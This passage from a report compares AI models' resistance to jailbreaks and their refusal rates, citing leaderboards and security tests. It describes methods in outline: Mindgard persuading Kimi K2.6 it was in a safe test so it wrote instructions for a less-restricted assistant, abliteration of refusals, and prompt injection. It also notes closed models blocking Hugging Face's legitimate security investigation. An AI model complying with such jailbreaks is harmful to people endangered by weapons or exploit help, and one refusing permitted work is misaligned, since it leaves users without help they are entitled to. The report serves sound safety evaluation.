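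FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the difficulty of the search more directly, by estimating what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four closed models. The table uses figures from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

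| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Counting each attack only once, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones worked on Grok 4.5, so expertise makes a large difference. A model could still have a small weakness even if 1,000 random attempts found nothing. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and describes the test as a minimum.

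All three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would easily count as universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI reported the attacker's time for that model instead of a dollar cost, so the model can't be placed exactly on this scale. The public jailbreak took 15 minutes.

### Mindgard's test and Moonshot's reply

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, jailbroke two other Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July 2026. It jailbroke K2.6 by interfering with the model's standing instructions and persuading it that it was in a safe test environment. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the process took a week, and K2.6 produced instructions for making bombs, drugs and chemical weapons. K2.6 at first declined some requests that would lead directly to harm, such as planning a bombing. It then wrote instructions for a second assistant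 with fewer limits, which gave more detailed answers.

Mindgard presented this as a demonstration. It shows that a determined tester could bypass the model's safeguards, but the news coverage includes no success rate or number of requests, so it is unclear how often the method works. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that the researchers did not establish whether the information about biological weapons or assassinations would work.

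According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published its findings on 12 September. Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment. It said it welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests.

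Moonshot's claim and Mindgard's finding can both be true, and FAR.AI found the same combination in K3.1 Pro. An internal refusal rate would counter Mindgard's finding only if Moonshot had measured it with comparable jailbreaks.

### Tasks that need no jailbreak

In some tests, mixture-of-experts models helped with potentially dangerous work when simply asked. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

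A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. In these tests the model worked as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that it assisted with offensive operations without objecting. The US government has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, although the British institute's participation is some check on possible bias.

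These results seem to conflict with Mistral AI's comparison, in which Kimi K3 refused 94% of malicious cybersecurity requests. The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. A model can reliably refuse to help rob a bank's customers, because the request states a harmful aim, and still agree to write an exploit for a known flaw, because that request could come from a security researcher.

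Refusal figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro vary widely between tests. The model refused 100% of direct requests in FAR.AI's test and 51% of malicious cybersecurity requests in Mistral AI's. In a comparison by Ubicloud, a cloud company, it scored 84% for refusing requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench. An updated version from August refused none of the 840 security tasks in Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*. Fireworks AI sells access to the model and presents the lack of refusals as an advantage.

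CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it. Security requests can therefore be legitimate, so a refusal rate of zero on them is not the same as an attack success rate of 100%. To interpret that refusal rate, a tester would also need to know how the model responds when the user's harmful purpose is clear.

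### Would the harmful answers work?

Earlier research found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which would limit the damage they do. FAR.AI checked for this in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. This makes it less likely that the successful attacks produced only nonsense, but the evidence is indirect, because a model can do well on chemistry questions and still give wrong instructions for making a weapon. Specialists could judge such answers better than a general-purpose classifier, and *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recommends that specialists in each field build public safety tests.

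Accuracy is easier to check in cybersecurity because an exploit either works or fails. Anthropic had GLM-5.3 attack Google Chrome in an isolated environment. The model produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. That difference is well within chance. On a harder internal test, which required full control over a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

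Kimi K3 also did worse than the most capable US models in the joint government evaluation. When told to attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with their 28.5, according to NIST. A failure to refuse therefore matters more in GLM-5.3 than in Kimi K3, at least for the hardest hacking tasks. These tests measure what the models can do when they cooperate, so they complement refusal tests.

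Moonshot tried to reduce the harm its model could do if it complied with a harmful request. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company lowered the offensive hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Maier notes that Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, a step that launch announcements don't usually report.

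This protection differs from refusal because no jailbreak can extract a skill the model lacks. It also survives the removal of refusals, though someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in, as OpenAI did with dangerous skills in its worst-case fine-tuning study. Moonshot's claim concerns hacking, but FAR.AI also got K3.1 Pro to help with chemical and biological attacks. The model's help with cyberattacks may be less useful than K3's would have been, but the success rate of up to 99.4% does not measure how useful the help was.

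### Eight models in one test

AIR-Bench, a Stanford University test of how well models refuse requests that government rules or company policies prohibit, offers a more even comparison. The table gives scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). The institute campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, but Stanford produced the scores. The maximum score is 1, and the last two columns show scores for two of the test's four categories.

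| Model | Weights | Architecture | Average | System and operational risks | Content safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | Not disclosed | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | Not disclosed | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | Open | Mixture of experts | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Mixture of experts | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | Mixture of experts | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
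| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | Mixture of experts | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | Mixture of experts | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | Not disclosed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The known mixture-of-experts models scored between 0.48 and 0.79, so the design does not determine the score. The number of active parameters does not explain the range either. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion per token, more than the other three open-weight models, and scored the lowest of the four. The two best models and the worst have undisclosed designs.

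Some of the differences reflect what developers want their models to refuse. The models differ most on system and operational risks, which include both cyberattacks and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law. A developer might allow such advice on purpose. The average also doesn't measure whether models answer harmless requests, so a very cautious model has an advantage. Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 ran in compressed 8-bit form, which could have changed their scores slightly.

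The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which launched on 1 December 2026 with 56 models, avoids some of these problems. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and ideology, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Unlike the AIR-Bench average, its score also accounts for over-refusal. One of its five parts, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse when attacked with common jailbreak techniques.

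Another part is adapted from FORTRESS, which Scale AI's *Fortress* describes as more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart, and a panel of language models judges the answers against criteria written for that request. These criteria should catch vague or useless answers more reliably than one general definition of harm.

Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release models, and with support from security companies that sell protection, so these partners have an interest in which risks the index covers. The index also ranks open-weight models separately. This ranking is more useful for studying model design because all of those models run without filters. However, most of the largest open-weight models of the past two years are mixtures of experts, so even this ranking has few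 dense models of similar ability for comparison.

### Mixture-of-experts models that did well

In Ubicloud's comparison, two open-weight mixture-of-experts models came very close to one of the leading closed models. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 98.0 | 99.5 |
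| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4 | 93.5 |

These scores are evidence that developers can train a mixture-of-experts model to refuse as reliably as a leading closed model on standard tests, but they are weaker evidence of robustness. Kimi K2.6 scored 100 for resisting jailbreaks, yet it is one of the models whose safeguards Mindgard bypassed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5, and FAR.AI bypassed its safeguards with a jailbreak from social media.

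Ubicloud used two 2023 attacks from JailbreakBench, PAIR and GCG. JailbreakBench publishes prompts for these attacks that were written against older models. If Ubicloud reused those prompts, the test shows only that newer models resist old prompts. Attacks run afresh against each model would be much harder to withstand.

Mixture-of-experts models also did well in some other tests. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next were among the three safest families in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, the study of 32 open models described earlier, and Qwen3 235B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on AIR-Bench. Google describes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as mixtures of experts, so closed models use the design too. Gemini 3 Pro did badly in Cisco's test conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break in FAR.AI's test.

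A model's result in one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker targets the model's user by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's rate as 64.7%. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's tests, but its own model's poor result does not suggest favouritism.

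### What else differs between the models

Gray Swan's results suggest that open-weight models are generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Many open-weight models are mixtures of experts, but the two groups also differ in several other ways, so the gap may not be due to architecture. Many developers of closed models do not disclose their designs, so nobody outside those companies can sort all the results by architecture.

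FAR.AI's leaderboard tests safeguards that include filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Claude Fable 5 may have withstood FAR.AI's attacks because the model refused or because another safeguard blocked the answer. An open-weight model running locally usually has no safeguards beyond its training.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in two settings. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning and the provider's filter switched on. In the second, another company hosted the official 4-bit weights with reasoning switched off and no filter. The architecture was the same in both, but the host, reasoning and filter all changed together, so a difference in refusals could not be traced to any one of them. Switching the filter and reasoning on and off separately, on the same host, would separate their effects.

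Turning on reasoning can change a model's attack success rate more than the architectural differences discussed earlier. In Cisco's test, attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off. Turning it on roughly halved the rate, a drop of more than 40 points, according to Help Net Security. By comparison, the widest gap in *SAFEX* between a mixture-of-experts model and its dense relative was 19.6 points.

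The date of a test matters for hosted models because a provider can change its safeguards without renaming the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly sent the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers. Most results barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Tests of downloaded weights are easier to repeat because the weights stay the same.

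Dense models can do just as badly. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The highest success rate, about 93%, was against Mistral Large 2, which is dense. Like the results for mixture-of-experts models, this result reflects the developer's training as well as the model's design.

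Access to the weights also makes some attacks possible regardless of architecture. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals by "abliteration", an edit that usually works by deleting the refusal direction described in an earlier section. Tom's Hardware reports that the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Nobody can make this edit to Claude or GPT-6 without first obtaining their weights, so a test that includes it will make open-weight models look worse even if their routers don't affect safety.
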